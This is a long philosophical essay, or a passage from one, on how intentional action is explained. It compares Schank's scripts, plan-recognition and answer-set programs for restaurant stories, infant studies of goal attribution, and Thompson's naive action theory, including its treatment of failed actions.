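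The distinction also shows what is missing from scripts. Handing over money after a meal is paying in a restaurant but probably an insult at a friend's house, unless everyone had agreed to share the cost of the food. Schank allowed for some variation, such as cafeterias where customers fetch their own food, but it is hard to see where the list of exceptions would end. This is a worse problem for scripts than for the coherence account. When the woman gives one shaken visitor tea and another brandy, "she is comforting him" explains both, though the two actions involve few of the same movements. A coherence theorist can therefore let the behaviour vary, but has to say what makes tea right for one visitor and brandy for the other.

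### When there is no script

The novelty objection is that scripts cannot explain new actions, because a script explains an action by showing that it is the usual thing to do at that point. Nobody has a script for steaming open a lodger's letter, for example, but a woman who does it still acts intentionally, and her curiosity and her belief that steam will open the envelope explain her action well enough.

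The objection also applies to ordinary cases. If wants and beliefs explain why she boils water for the letter, it would be strange if something of a different kind explained why she boils it for tea. More probably, a want and a belief explain both, and tea-making is so familiar that nobody bothers to mention them. On this view, a script helps an onlooker work out quickly what somebody wants and believes, but it is those wants and beliefs that explain the action.

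Another problem is where scripts come from. There has to be a first time, as Levy pointed out about catching flying objects. Schank says that children learn scripts through repeated experience, but somebody has to provide that experience. Bower and colleagues list this among the theory's unsolved problems, asking how anyone learns a new script if people can understand a new situation only as an instance of a script they already have.

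Kautz's program can recognise only plans that are already in its hierarchy. Suppose the hierarchy includes dealing with the post, which involves picking up a letter, but not opening letters with steam. If the program is told that the woman boils water and picks up the letter, its simplest explanation is that she is dealing with the post and also making tea, filling a bottle or descaling the kettle. Kautz suggests that a program could handle simple mistakes by adding a top-level action called Error, whose only part can be any single action. The program might then classify the woman's ingenuity as a mistake. Kautz calls the inability to recognise new plans a serious limitation, although he adds that understanding them might be treated as an advanced kind of learning.

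Schank and Abelson did not expect scripts to cover everything. According to notes on their book on the website CogSci Summaries, outside stereotyped situations one needs a model of the actors' goals and the plans available for achieving them. Schank had already made the point in 1975 with a short story in which John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to go and get some arsenic. Readers have no script for becoming a supervisor, but they follow the story easily, as they would if John wanted to be king. Schank's explanation is that they recognise a general goal, power, and know some of the ways people pursue it. If the story left out John's ambition, he might only want the arsenic to kill rats.

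Schank's example is a hungry bear in a forest where the animals can talk. A bear that has always taken honey from the same nest follows a script, but one that is new to the forest has to make a plan. It wants to eat, so it must find food, go to it and take it. If someone else has the food, the bear can ask for it, give a reason for handing it over, bargain, threaten or steal. To choose, it has to consider, among other things, whether the owner wants something and whether the bear itself is honest. A threat will work only if the owner fears what the bear threatens to do. "It is fetching honey, as usual" seemed enough to explain the first bear's action, but to explain why the new bear is growling at the bees, we have to say what it wants and what the bees fear.

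### Soup on the house

Even restaurant visits don't always follow the script. In one experiment by Bower and colleagues, 24 students read longer stories in which something occasionally interrupted the routine, such as a French menu the customer could not read. The students later recalled 53% of the interruptions and 38% of the routine actions. Bower and colleagues suggest that readers saw the interruptions as the point of the story.

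Programs that rely on scripts are weakest at the interesting parts of a story. In 2007 Erik Mueller published a system that answered questions about restaurant stories. It found the last action in the script that the story mentioned and treated all the earlier ones as having happened too. Zhang, Benton and Inclezan (2018), in *An Application of ASP Theories of Intentions to Understanding Restaurant Scenarios*, report that Mueller's system answered 70% of the questions correctly in a test using 124 excerpts from the web and Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books.

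But if Nicole orders lentil soup in a vegetarian restaurant, the waitress might bring it and tell her it is on the house. Nicole enjoys the soup and leaves. Leaving comes after paying in the script, so Mueller's system would record that Nicole paid. The only remedy within the system is to write a second script in which the customer doesn't pay. Somebody would then have to write a third for the customer whose friend pays, and so on for every foreseeable exception.

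*An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the script with characters who have goals. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. Each character has "activities", which are sequences of actions paired with a goal, and an activity can contain smaller activities with goals of their own. The program tracks which goals are active, how far the character has got and what she will do next. The underlying theory of intentions, by Justin Blount and others, was inspired by Bratman.

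The two 2018 papers discuss three ways in which Nicole's meal can depart from the routine. When the soup is free, the purpose of paying has already been achieved, so she leaves without paying. When the soup is not on the menu, her activity can no longer succeed, so she stops. When the waitress brings miso soup, the reader should look for an explanation, such as that the waitress or the cook misunderstood the order. A script only places paying before leaving, so a program must also represent the purpose of paying to predict when a customer will skip it.

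It also needs intentions that last. The researchers build on an earlier theory by Chitta Baral and Michael Gelfond, whose two main principles are that people normally do what they intend as soon as they can and that "unfulfilled intentions persist". Nicole may do nothing relevant for twenty minutes while she waits for her soup, but the program still has to represent her as someone who is going to eat.

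The success of a program that uses goals and intentions doesn't show that they are necessary. Inclezan and colleagues also simplified the problem by assuming one customer, one waiter, one cook and one dish. They gave every customer the same goal, to stop being hungry, so the program never had to infer what anyone wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that they could treat only the customer as driven by goals, and use the simpler theory for the staff, with a moderate loss of coverage.

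A coherence theorist might also dispute the labels. The program's record that Nicole is three steps into her meal is classed as a "mental" property, but it could equally represent the fact that she is having dinner. This objection seems fair for much of what the program stores, but less convincing for the goals attached to the steps. The program must represent each step's goal separately from the step itself, or it could not detect that someone else has already achieved that goal. The coherence account can explain this if paying is a means to settling up with the restaurant and the waitress has settled up for Nicole, but that explanation depends mainly on the relation of means to end and very little on the standard sequence.

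### New actions from familiar parts

The obvious reply to the novelty objection is that new actions are made of old ones. The woman has never steamed open a letter, but she has boiled water and opened envelopes hundreds of times. Perhaps people understand new actions as they understand new sentences, by knowing the parts and how they combine. Schank's description of plans suggests this, since he calls the sequences that make up a plan "sort of mini-scripts".

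Knowing the individual actions is not enough, because they can be combined in too many ways. Kautz considered letting his program construct new plans by linking actions whenever the effects of one provide the conditions for another. He decided against it because the number of possible plans would be infinite and he had no good way of controlling the search.

Another version of the reply is that the new action belongs to a more general routine, such as using heat to loosen something stuck. People do seem to have such general patterns, as the nurse and the hygienist suggest. But Bower and colleagues point out that a visit to a cardiologist is also a visit to a doctor, a visit to a professional, and a case of going somewhere and talking to someone. A more general routine covers more new actions but explains less about each of them. For example, the routine of going somewhere and talking to someone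 does little to explain why the patient has taken off his shirt.

The reply is stronger if it appeals to how things work. Boiling water makes steam, steam softens gum, and an envelope's flap lifts when its gum is soft. These are facts about kettles and envelopes, so a coherence theorist can use them to connect the woman's actions without mentioning her beliefs. The theorist can also explain why the woman isn't boiling water to fog the window, since she later uses the softened gum but not the fog. This answers the novelty objection for new actions that succeed.

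But suppose the lodger has used a glue that steam does not affect. The woman stands at the kettle for ten minutes, holding the envelope over the spout and picking at the flap. Boiling the water is no longer a means to opening the letter. If she were making tea with a broken kettle, the routine could still connect switching it on with the tea, since that is how people make tea. Here there is no routine, and the facts about steam and glue don't connect the kettle with the letter either. We can still see what she is trying to do, but apparently only because we realise she thinks the steam will work.

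## Seeing goals without ascribing beliefs: infancy research since 1995

We apparently have to realise what the woman at the kettle believes about steam to see what she is trying to do. But babies under one seem to see goals in some of the behaviour they watch, although they show little sign of knowing that other people have beliefs. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have argued that babies do this without thinking about anyone's mind. If so, an observer can sometimes recognise a purpose just from how a movement fits its surroundings and its result, which is the sort of evidence a coherence theorist has to rely on.

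### The circle and the barrier

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed twelve-month-olds a short animation until they lost interest. In it, a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed two new versions. In one, the small circle made the same jump although nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

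The researchers measured how long the babies looked, since babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The babies looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, which was new to them. If they had remembered only the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path.

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, also describes a control condition in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump served no purpose. Babies who had watched this version did not show the same preference in the test. In later experiments, nine-month-olds responded to the original animation much as the twelve-month-olds had.

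Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain the results by what they call the teleological stance. An observer who takes this stance relates an action to its end state and to the physical constraints on it, such as a barrier. She treats the end state as the goal if and only if the action looks like the most sensible way to reach it under those constraints. Jumping is sensible when a barrier is in the way, but without one she should expect movement in a straight line.

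An observer can also infer the circumstances of an action from the action itself. If we see a man twisting a corkscrew into a bottle, we assume there is a cork in it. In another experiment Csibra describes, a screen hid the space a ball was jumping over. When the screen came away, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the space was empty. The laws of physics did not require an obstacle, but the jump made sense only if there was one.

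Babies seem to judge people in the same way. Fourteen-month-olds watched a woman light up an object by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most of them later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority did, presumably because they thought she would have used her hands if she could.

Csibra and Gergely begin their paper with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". Although the answers sound interchangeable, the first refers to what comes after the crossing and the second to a state that comes before it. We nevertheless judge the second answer by asking whether wanting to be on the other side would make crossing reasonable, not whether it would force the chicken across. Csibra and Gergely conclude that when we explain an action by a desire, we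 give a teleological explanation and add that the goal is in the agent's mind.

This resembles Thompson's claim that naive explanations are more basic than sophisticated ones. But being on the other side is a state of affairs, not a wider action, so a coherence theorist would have to say that the chicken's steps are parts of *getting* there.

### What the babies were doing

The barrier study is about observers, and it supports the weak claim about evidence, since it suggests that even babies can identify an agent's goal from how its actions fit their surroundings. It doesn't follow that having a goal consists in that fit. The small circle had no goals, since a programmer had chosen its path, but its jump was as efficient as a person's. A coherence theorist can rightly reply that circles do not act, but then efficient movement towards a result is not enough for intentional action, much as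 Ryle's migrating bird showed that fitting a larger pattern is not enough.

Even as a study of observers, the 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues leaves open whether the babies ascribed mental states to the circle. Adults who watch such films often say that the circle *wants* to reach the other one and *thinks* it can't pass through the rectangle. As long as the ascribed beliefs are true, an observer who ascribes them will make the same predictions as one who looks only at the barrier and the goal. The paper's title borrows Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as if it had beliefs and desires. By 1998 Csibra and Gergely preferred the simpler interpretation, on which the babies ascribed no mental states, but they admitted that they could not show it was correct.

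They did suggest a test with autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks that require them to ascribe mental states. If seeing goals depends on ascribing mental states, these children should also have difficulty with films like the one about the circle. Csibra later cited studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as other people did. This is good evidence that people can see goals even when they have difficulty ascribing mental states, though it is less direct evidence about which ability one-year-olds use.

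### The toy that never came apart

In the barrier study, the circle always reached its destination. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) examined how children interpret an action that fails.

He tested forty eighteen-month-olds in four groups of ten, using five objects built in his laboratory so that no child could have played with them before. One was a wooden dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard at both ends. Another was a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. One group saw an adult succeed with each object three times. A second group saw him fail three times. His hand slid off one end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down beside the button, and he showed no disappointment in his face or words. A third group saw him handle the objects in other ways, and a fourth provided a baseline. Each child then had twenty seconds with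 each object.

The children who had seen only failures completed the acts as often as those who had seen successes, and children in the other two groups seldom did. In a second experiment, Meltzoff replaced the adult with a mechanical device whose pincers made the same movements on the dumbbell, including the slip. Children who watched the device were less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than those who watched the adult. Meltzoff concluded that eighteen-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions. The limit to people is doubtful, because younger babies appear to attribute goals to circles. The 2024 review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers* also reports that infants of six and a half months can identify the goals of a humanoid robot.

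An account that uses only completed sequences has trouble explaining Meltzoff's result. The children saw a complete sequence in which a man picked up a dumbbell, pulled, and lost his grip, but they did not see the halves come apart. They could not have filled in the missing step from a script, since they had never seen anyone use these toys.

The teleological stance does better, because an observer can ask what end state the action *would* be a sensible way to reach. Pulling outwards on both ends of a dumbbell is a sensible way to separate them. But this interpretation requires more than the stance as Csibra and Gergely first defined it. Given where the man's hands were, his pull was not an efficient way to separate anything, so the observer has to see that it would have worked if his grip had held.

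Younger children apparently can't do this. When Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello repeated the experiment in 1999, eighteen-month-olds again completed the acts, but twelve-month-olds seldom did. Csibra suggests that the task is hard because children have to replace the ending they saw with another. He and his colleagues therefore made a film with no ending. A large ball follows a small one, goes round a barrier when the gap is too narrow for it, and leaves the screen still in pursuit. When the researchers widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. When they extended the scene to show the small ball stopping, the babies looked longer if the large ball went past it. The babies seem to have worked out that the large ball was trying to catch the small one, though they had never seen it do so.

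### Learning about the man or about the toy

Meltzoff's result has held up better than his interpretation of it. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected that the failed attempts had taught the children about the toys rather than about the man's intentions. For example, a man who dangles beads over the rim of a cylinder and drops them outside has nearly shown the children that the beads can go inside.

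Huang and her colleagues tested forty children with an average age of nineteen months. Three groups saw what three of Meltzoff's groups had seen. A new group saw each toy before and after the act, but a cardboard screen hid the act, so these children never saw anyone try to do anything. The table gives the average proportion of toys with which children performed the act.

| What the children saw | Within 20 seconds | As their first action |
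|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 60% |
| The adult failing | 54% | 32% |
| Only the toy before and after | 48% | 26% |
| The adult handling the toy in other ways | 25% | 12% |

The top three groups did not differ significantly over the full twenty seconds. Huang and colleagues think this weakens the case that the children in the second group had read the man's intention. In a further experiment, children saw the relevant parts of the toys placed next to each other, but no failed or successful attempt. They too performed as many of the acts as those who had seen a full demonstration.

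The comparison with the before-and-after group is less damaging to Meltzoff's interpretation than it looks. Those children had seen the finished result, which the children who watched failures never did, so they may have arrived at the same act in a different way. With ten children in a group, the difference between 48% and 25% was also not statistically significant. The results for first actions are harder for Meltzoff to explain. If the children had understood what the man was trying to do, one would expect many of them to do it straight away, but after watching him fail they usually did something else first. Perhaps three failures had put them off his method, or perhaps they explored the toy and found out for themselves what it was for.

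A coherence theorist might accept either explanation. If the children learned that beads fit into cylinders, they learned a fact about means and ends, like the fact that steam softens gum. But then the experiment gives little evidence of how they understood the man.

### Facts in place of beliefs

The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler extend teleological explanation to adults. Peters (2019), in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, illustrates their view with a woman who sees her train about to leave and runs for it. The usual explanation is that she wants to catch the train and believes that running will help. On the teleological view, we explain her running by the facts that the train is leaving, that running will get her there in time, and that catching one's train to work is a good thing to do. Perner and Frank Esken give the similar example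 of a baker who gets up at three because he has to have the bread ready by seven. They claim that we explain most actions like this, and think about states of mind only in special cases.

Perner's notion of a goal is richer than that of Csibra and Gergely, for whom a goal is just the state that a system tends to reach as circumstances vary. Perner requires that the goal be worth reaching in some way, which resembles Anscombe's demand for a desirability characterisation.

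Perner and Roessler developed the view partly to explain how children answer a well-known test. A child watches Sally put a marble in one box and leave the room. While she is away, somebody moves the marble to another box. Asked where Sally will look for it, three-year-olds usually point to the box that now contains the marble. From about four, they point to the box where she left it. Perner and Roessler suggest that three-year-olds expect people to do what they have good reason to do, and Sally has good reason to go where the marble is. (Some experiments that measure where babies look, without asking them anything, suggest an understanding of false beliefs in the first year, but other researchers have had trouble replicating such results.)

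The test is also the hardest case for the view. When Sally goes to the empty box, no fact about the marble makes that sensible. The woman steaming her lodger's letter raises the same problem.

Csibra and Gergely accept that the teleological stance fails when an agent acts on a false belief. They think children solve this problem by inventing unreal states of affairs and locating them in the agent's mind. They compare this to the way mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that negative numbers could have square roots. We can still use the teleological stance when people's beliefs are true, just as we can do most arithmetic without imaginary numbers. This is a sensible account of how children develop, but it concedes that explaining actions based on false beliefs requires mental states.

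Perner and Roessler concede less. They think a four-year-old can reason, without thinking about beliefs, that *if* the marble were still in the first box, Sally would have good reason to go there. But the marble might have been in many other places, each of which would give her a reason to go somewhere else, so the child has to choose the supposition that Sally is going by. In this case the child can choose it by recalling what Sally saw, which is a fact about her past. A person's past is less help when she has formed a false belief by guessing or reasoning badly, because it may fit several beliefs equally well.

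Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, offers a different reply. A football referee blows the final whistle after 85 minutes, thinking that 90 have passed. The rule he should follow is to blow when 90 minutes are up, not when he *believes* they are. If the rule were about his belief, he would have made no mistake. Stout infers that the referee's belief is not his reason. Jonathan Dancy, another philosopher who rejects psychological reasons, allows us to say that the referee blew because 90 minutes had passed, "as he believes", even though they had not. Stout finds this extraordinary, because he thinks a true explanation can't cite a falsehood. He prefers to say that the referee was working on the assumption that 90 minutes had passed. On this view, the referee's belief is a feature of how he was proceeding, not an extra input to it.

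Stout seems right about the rule, and his talk of how the referee was proceeding may appeal to a coherence theorist. But it is still true that the referee was working on a false assumption, and we need this fact to explain why he blew his whistle when a colleague with a working watch would have waited. On Stout's own account, stating this fact amounts to saying what the referee believed.

### The objection from "but she doesn't believe it"

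Peters also objects to the claim about ordinary cases. It is natural to say that the woman is running because that's the way to catch the train, but very odd to add that she doesn't believe this. He infers that the factual explanation is shorthand, and that anyone who gives it tacitly ascribes the belief.

This does not follow from the oddness, which shows only that we would withdraw the explanation if we learned that she lacked the belief. We may still have explained her running without thinking about her beliefs. As with filling the kettle and making tea, the entailment does not settle which explanation is more basic.

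Peters also draws on studies by the social psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues, who collected over 6,000 explanations from more than 700 people. On average, people explained 80% of their own actions and 60% of other people's by citing the agent's reasons, which Malle understands as the contents of beliefs and desires. But Malle counts "Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner" as citing a belief, even though the sentence doesn't mention one. Explanations like this were more common than those that mention a mental state, and Perner could count them as evidence for his own view.

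The difference between the two percentages is a bigger problem for Perner, who says that we understand other people's reasons much as we understand our own. People mention background causes, such as a man's being too lazy to vote, more often when they explain what others do than when they explain their own actions. Malle found that they do this no less often for friends, whose situation they know better, though they gave more reasons when he asked them to make the other person look good. Peters grants that these differences alone do not show that people use a different method for others than for themselves. But the differences do suggest that we often explain what someone did without looking for the facts that made it sensible.

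### Rats, lilies and reckless driving

Perhaps neither model covers every action. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines that Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Sarah loves lilies, and she likes it when anyone gives her flowers. Each fact would justify the purchase, but Ashwin may have acted on only one. This is a version of Davidson's challenge applied to reasons for choosing a means.

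Butterfill describes two answers. The Mentalist says Ashwin's reason is whichever consideration figures in the state of mind he acts on. The Teleologist says his reason depends on how his action works. If buying lilies normally cheers someone up only because she likes lilies, her liking them is his reason, whatever he may think about it. On Ruth Millikan's version, what counts as working normally depends on why actions of this sort have succeeded in the past. The Mentalist and the Teleologist may agree in every case about what Ashwin's reason is and disagree only about what makes it his reason.

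Butterfill uses an experiment with rats against the Mentalist. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine taught rats to press a lever for sugar solution, then made them ill so that they developed an aversion to it. When the rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it as much as before, and stopped only after they encountered the solution again. If they had been responding to a learned association with something they disliked, they should have pressed less from the start. It looks as if they were pressing to get the solution and had not yet discovered that they no longer liked it. So their behaviour had a purpose, though rats presumably don't reflect on their reasons.

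Butterfill argues against the Teleologist with the example of Tom, who wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom is acting irrationally by his own standards, not in a blind frenzy or from a mistake about her tastes. The Teleologist can identify reasons only by the conditions under which an action normally succeeds, so she can't explain what Tom is getting wrong. This example is less convincing than the rat example, because Tom may half hope that Ayesha will be impressed after all.

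Butterfill concludes that some purposive actions happen because they are in fact reasonable, and others happen partly because the agent sees them as reasonable. The same person can act in both ways. The woman in the kitchen may warm the teapot without thinking about why, even though there is a good reason to do it. When she steams open the letter, she is probably acting on a reason she could state.

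Butterfill's two theorists both start from the premise that Ashwin *intends* to cheer Sarah up. They disagree about what connects the lilies with that purpose, and neither has yet said what it is for Ashwin to have it. Their disagreement therefore doesn't yet support a coherence theorist who might hope to keep the first kind of action and leave the second to the mental-state account.

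## Naive action theory and the problem of failed action, 2008 onwards

Ashwin buys lilies in order to cheer Sarah up. Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) suggests an unusually simple account of what it is for him to have that purpose: he is cheering her up, and buying the lilies is one stage of doing so. The second part of the book is the fullest modern argument for explaining actions by other actions. The hardest people for this approach to explain are those who fail at what they set out to do, or who haven't yet started.

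### Making an omelette and wanting to make one

A cook who is breaking eggs may say he is doing it "because I'm making an omelette" or "because I want to make an omelette". (Wanting an omelette is different, since a person can want one and hope that somebody else will cook it.) Both explanations refer to the same action, making an omelette, and differ only in how they relate the cook to it.

Most philosophers treat the second explanation as the real one. *Life and Action, again* (2009), on the blog In the Space of Reasons, quotes Thompson's description of the picture behind this preference, a movement "from inner to outer, from mind to world", in which a desire comes first and an action results from it. Thompson thinks this picture goes with a tendency to treat actions as if they were instantaneous. If breaking eggs and making an omelette were two separate moments, something else would have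 to connect them, and a desire would be the obvious candidate. But making an omelette takes several minutes, and the cook is already doing it when he breaks the eggs.

Thompson considers four statements the cook could make: he is making an omelette, he is trying to make one, he intends to make one, or he wants to make one. Speaks notes that any of the four can stand on either side of "because", which gives sixteen forms of explanation. For example, the cook may want to buy eggs because he is trying to make an omelette. Thompson also claims that each statement entails the ones after it, so he accepts that anyone who is making an omelette intends and wants to make one.

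One could object that people try to do things they don't believe they will manage. If intending to do something requires believing that one will manage it, then trying does not entail intending. Thompson replies that "intend" has a sense that requires no belief. He thinks "want" is ambiguous too, since we understand someone who says he wants to do what he ought to do, not what he wants to do.

Speaks extracts from Thompson the criterion that a person is doing X intentionally if and only if there is some Y that she is doing because she is doing X. By this criterion, the woman in the kitchen is making tea intentionally, since she is filling the kettle because she is making tea. She is not fogging the window intentionally, since there is nothing she is doing because she is fogging it.

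### Walking to school

"John walked to school" and "John was walking to school" are both in the past tense, but only the first implies that he arrived. Grammarians call this a difference of aspect. The first sentence is perfective and presents the walk as complete, while the second is imperfective and presents it as under way. In Thompson's examples, a person who was walking to school may have been gunned down or kidnapped by aliens, or may still be on his way.

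Speaks (2009) explains in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations* that naive explanations always cite the imperfective. "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school" gives a reason. "I walked to the corner because I walked to school" does not, or at least we would naturally take it to mean something else. We can also explain the walk to the corner by saying that John wanted, intended or was trying to walk to school. Thompson argues that all these explanations place the walk to the corner in a process that is still developing.

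He therefore says that wanting and intending are more like actions in progress than like beliefs. We believe *that* something is so, but we intend *to do* something, and it is hard to restate the second form as the first. "I intend that I walk to school" seems to describe a habit, because the English present tense has no perfective. "I intend that I am walking to school" makes the speaker sound indifferent to whether she gets there. Speaks also lists "I intend that I will have walked to school", which is clumsy but seems fairly close to what she means.

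According to Bianchin's *Intentions and Intentionality* (2015), Thompson grants that languages mark aspect in different ways but claims that the underlying distinction is always there. Even so, the grammar suggests only that wants and intentions are directed at actions that are not yet complete, which is a weaker conclusion than Thompson's. They need not be incomplete actions themselves, just as a photograph of an unfinished house need not be an unfinished photograph. People also want incompatible things for years. If wanting were an early stage of acting, a man who wanted both to marry and to become a monk would be at an early stage of doing both.

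### A society without "want"

In his most sustained argument for the priority of naive explanation, Thompson asks us to imagine people who have no other kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reconstructs why they might need more words. Their actions happen in stages. A woman buying watercress on Thursday says she is doing it because she is making a salad on Friday. If someone then asks whether she is making a salad, she says no. To avoid this confusion, her people could start saying "I'm going to make a salad", and then "I intend to" for an action still at the planning stage and "I want to" for one at an even earlier stage. If that is what the words are for, they describe how far an action has progressed rather than a state of mind.

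In Speaks's version, "going to" comes before the psychological verbs because it works like the imperfective. We can say that someone is greasing a tin because she is going to bake a cake, but hardly because she *will* bake one. And "she was going to bake a cake" does not entail that there was ever a cake. Speakers add the psychological verbs later, when they want to distinguish the people they expect to finish from those they don't.

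Thompson compares naive explanation to barter. People can swap eggs for milk without having money or credit, and it would be absurd to analyse every such swap as two purchases, two loans and the cancellation of two debts. He thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they find a desire behind every naive explanation.

Speaks (2009), in *Some objections to naive action theory*, asks why we couldn't equally imagine people who have only sophisticated explanations. Even if we couldn't, the order in which people might acquire words doesn't determine what makes sentences containing them true. People talked about fevers long before anyone talked about bacteria, but bacteria were already causing some of those fevers. The story shows that "want" and "intend" *could* have begun as ways of reporting progress, but the woman who buys the watercress may still have had something in mind when she bought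 it.

### Pushing a stone

The criterion has the strange consequence that anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many things intentionally. If the woman is filling the kettle because she is making tea, she has a reason for filling it, so she is filling it intentionally. By the criterion, she must then be doing something else because she is filling the kettle, such as holding it under the tap. She is doing that intentionally too, so she must be doing something else because she is holding it there, and so on.

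Thompson argues that intentional actions can be divided into ever shorter intentional actions. Suppose a man intentionally pushes a stone along a path from α to ω, passing β about halfway. If a curtain hid the second half of the path, an onlooker could ask why he was pushing the stone to β, and he could reply that he was pushing it to ω. So he apparently pushed it to β intentionally, as part of pushing it to ω. The same applies to a point halfway to β, and to every shorter stretch. Thompson thinks we can divide raising an arm in the same way, since it also moves a limb from one place to another. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, adds that actions without movement can also be divided. Someone who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has also waited until 12:02.

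Anscombe thought that the division of an intentional action into smaller ones ended with the movement of the arm, because the man at her pump cannot say how he flexes his muscles. Thompson thinks the division can continue without end, and that this looks absurd only to people who assume that an agent must have had a thought about each thing he does intentionally.

Douglas Lavin takes up the argument in "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013). A basic action is something a person does without doing anything else as a means to it. Causal theorists rely on such actions because they need a point where the agent's reasoning stops and a movement with the right mental cause begins. Lavin objects that an action with no means and ends inside it would not be an action. Small develops the objection by arguing that if tying his shoelaces were a basic action, a person would be much like a spectator of it,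 since he would not understand how its details contributed to what he was doing.

Setiya replies to Thompson that the man does not push the stone to β intentionally, because he doesn't care whether it passes through β and only foresees that it will. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, picks a point δ at random and notes that the man may have no idea where it is. If someone had told him to push the stone to δ, he would have had to find out where it was. He can push it to the front door because he can recognise the door when he gets there. These objections seem right about arbitrary points on the path. Hornsby thinks Thompson goes wrong by treating an activity as a series of completed actions. She compares ongoing activity to liquid in a bottle, of which we can ask how much there is but not how many.

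There is also a regress on the other side. Small's example is a Gibson, made by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion. Knowing this is useless to someone who can't mix a Martini, and knowing how to mix one by combining gin and vermouth is useless to someone who can't pour. If every piece of know-how depended on another in this way, nobody could put any of it into practice, so we must know how to do some things directly. Small accepts this but agrees with Lavin that skill can't be mindless. He suggests that skilled actions also contain means and ends, though in a different form from actions that result from deliberation.

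Basic actions could be a serious problem for a coherence theorist. If an action is intentional because it is the whole that explains its parts, then a basic action, which has no such parts, cannot be intentional in that way. She could say that raising an arm is intentional because it is part of signalling. But someone may raise an arm for no further reason, and then the action has no such parts and doesn't belong to a larger action.

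Another of Hornsby's examples raises a problem even if there are no basic actions. Clare goes for a run with no particular distance in mind. After a quarter of a mile, she notices distances marked on the track and decides to run a mile, which she does. The first quarter is *part* of her mile, but she did not run it *because* she was running a mile. So an action can be part of a wider intentional action without being done for the sake of that wider action. Her stride need not have changed at the quarter-mile mark, and the obvious difference from then on is that she had decided to run a mile.

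### The unexplained "because"

Bianchin argues that explaining one process by a larger one is not special to human action. A tree may be leaning because it is falling, and Thompson's criterion would then imply that the tree is falling intentionally. Thompson agrees that the grammar of aspect applies far beyond human action, but he excludes the tree by requiring that "because" have the sense it has when we give someone's reason.

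Speaks complains that Thompson does not explain the sense of "because" on which his theory relies. Given a complete list of a person's actions and mental states, and of what caused what, we could use Davidson's early theory to work out which of her actions were intentional, apart from the problem of deviant causal chains. On Thompson's theory, we would also need to know which things she was doing *because* she was doing others. We can't work this out from counterfactuals. A man who broke his nose because he tripped on a rug would not have broken it if he hadn't tripped, but tripping was not his reason. This leaves Davidson's challenge unanswered. We want to know why the heir was mixing poison because he was sparing Charles pain and not because he was getting him out of the way, but the theory assumes from the start that one of these is true.

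Speaks also argues against Thompson from Setiya's principle that people who act intentionally are always doing something they believe they are doing. Setiya had argued that the belief-desire theory can't explain why this must be so, and it isn't obvious how relations among actions could explain it either. Thompson grants, at least for the sake of argument, that an agent must grasp the connection between what she is doing and why, "even if only inarticulately". But this makes the agent's understanding a further condition rather than deriving it from the structure of the action. Speaks wonders whether a naive theorist could explain belief in terms of intentional action, which would be a much more ambitious project.

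### No jelly in the cupboard

A woman says that she is getting a knife because she is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but there is no jelly. Speaks uses the example to set out the failure objection as an argument for sophisticated explanation:

1. The woman is not making the sandwich, so it is false that she is getting the knife *because* she is making it.
2. She is still getting the knife for a reason, which must be something like her wanting to make the sandwich.
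3. If there had been jelly, everything would have seemed the same to her when she reached for the knife, so her reason would have been the same.
4. Therefore, even people who succeed act because of what they want, and not because of what they are doing.

The argument resembles a famous one about perception. Someone who hallucinates a dagger is not aware of any dagger, but his experience may be just like that of someone who sees one. Some philosophers have concluded that even the person who sees a dagger is directly aware only of something in his mind.

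Thompson replies by extending the argument. If there are no clean knives either, the woman is not even getting a knife, so she has a reason only for *trying* to get one. By the reasoning of step 3, someone who does get a knife also had a reason only for trying. Nobody would ever have a reason to do anything, which Thompson thinks is absurd. Speaks is not sure that it is absurd, and points out that the reply would show that the argument is mistaken without showing where.

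Thompson's remarks about the imperfective suggest that the argument may go wrong at step 1. The woman could have been making a sandwich even if no sandwich ever appears.

### When "she is making tea" stops being true

How well this reply works depends on the kind of failure. Suppose first that the woman in the kitchen smashes her teapot after boiling the water, and gives up. As with the power cut, she was making tea until then, and that was why she filled the kettle. According to Small, a special explanation is needed only when someone doesn't finish what she was doing, and here the smashed teapot provides one. The failure objection therefore doesn't work in this case.

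Now suppose that the caddy was empty from the start because her lodger had used the last of the tea. If the neighbour has some, we would probably say that she is making tea and has run into a problem. But if she is snowed in and cannot get any more, then by the test that Small's remark gives us, she is not making tea when she fills the kettle. Nothing unusual has to happen for her to fail, and she would need luck to succeed, such as finding an old tea bag behind the flour.

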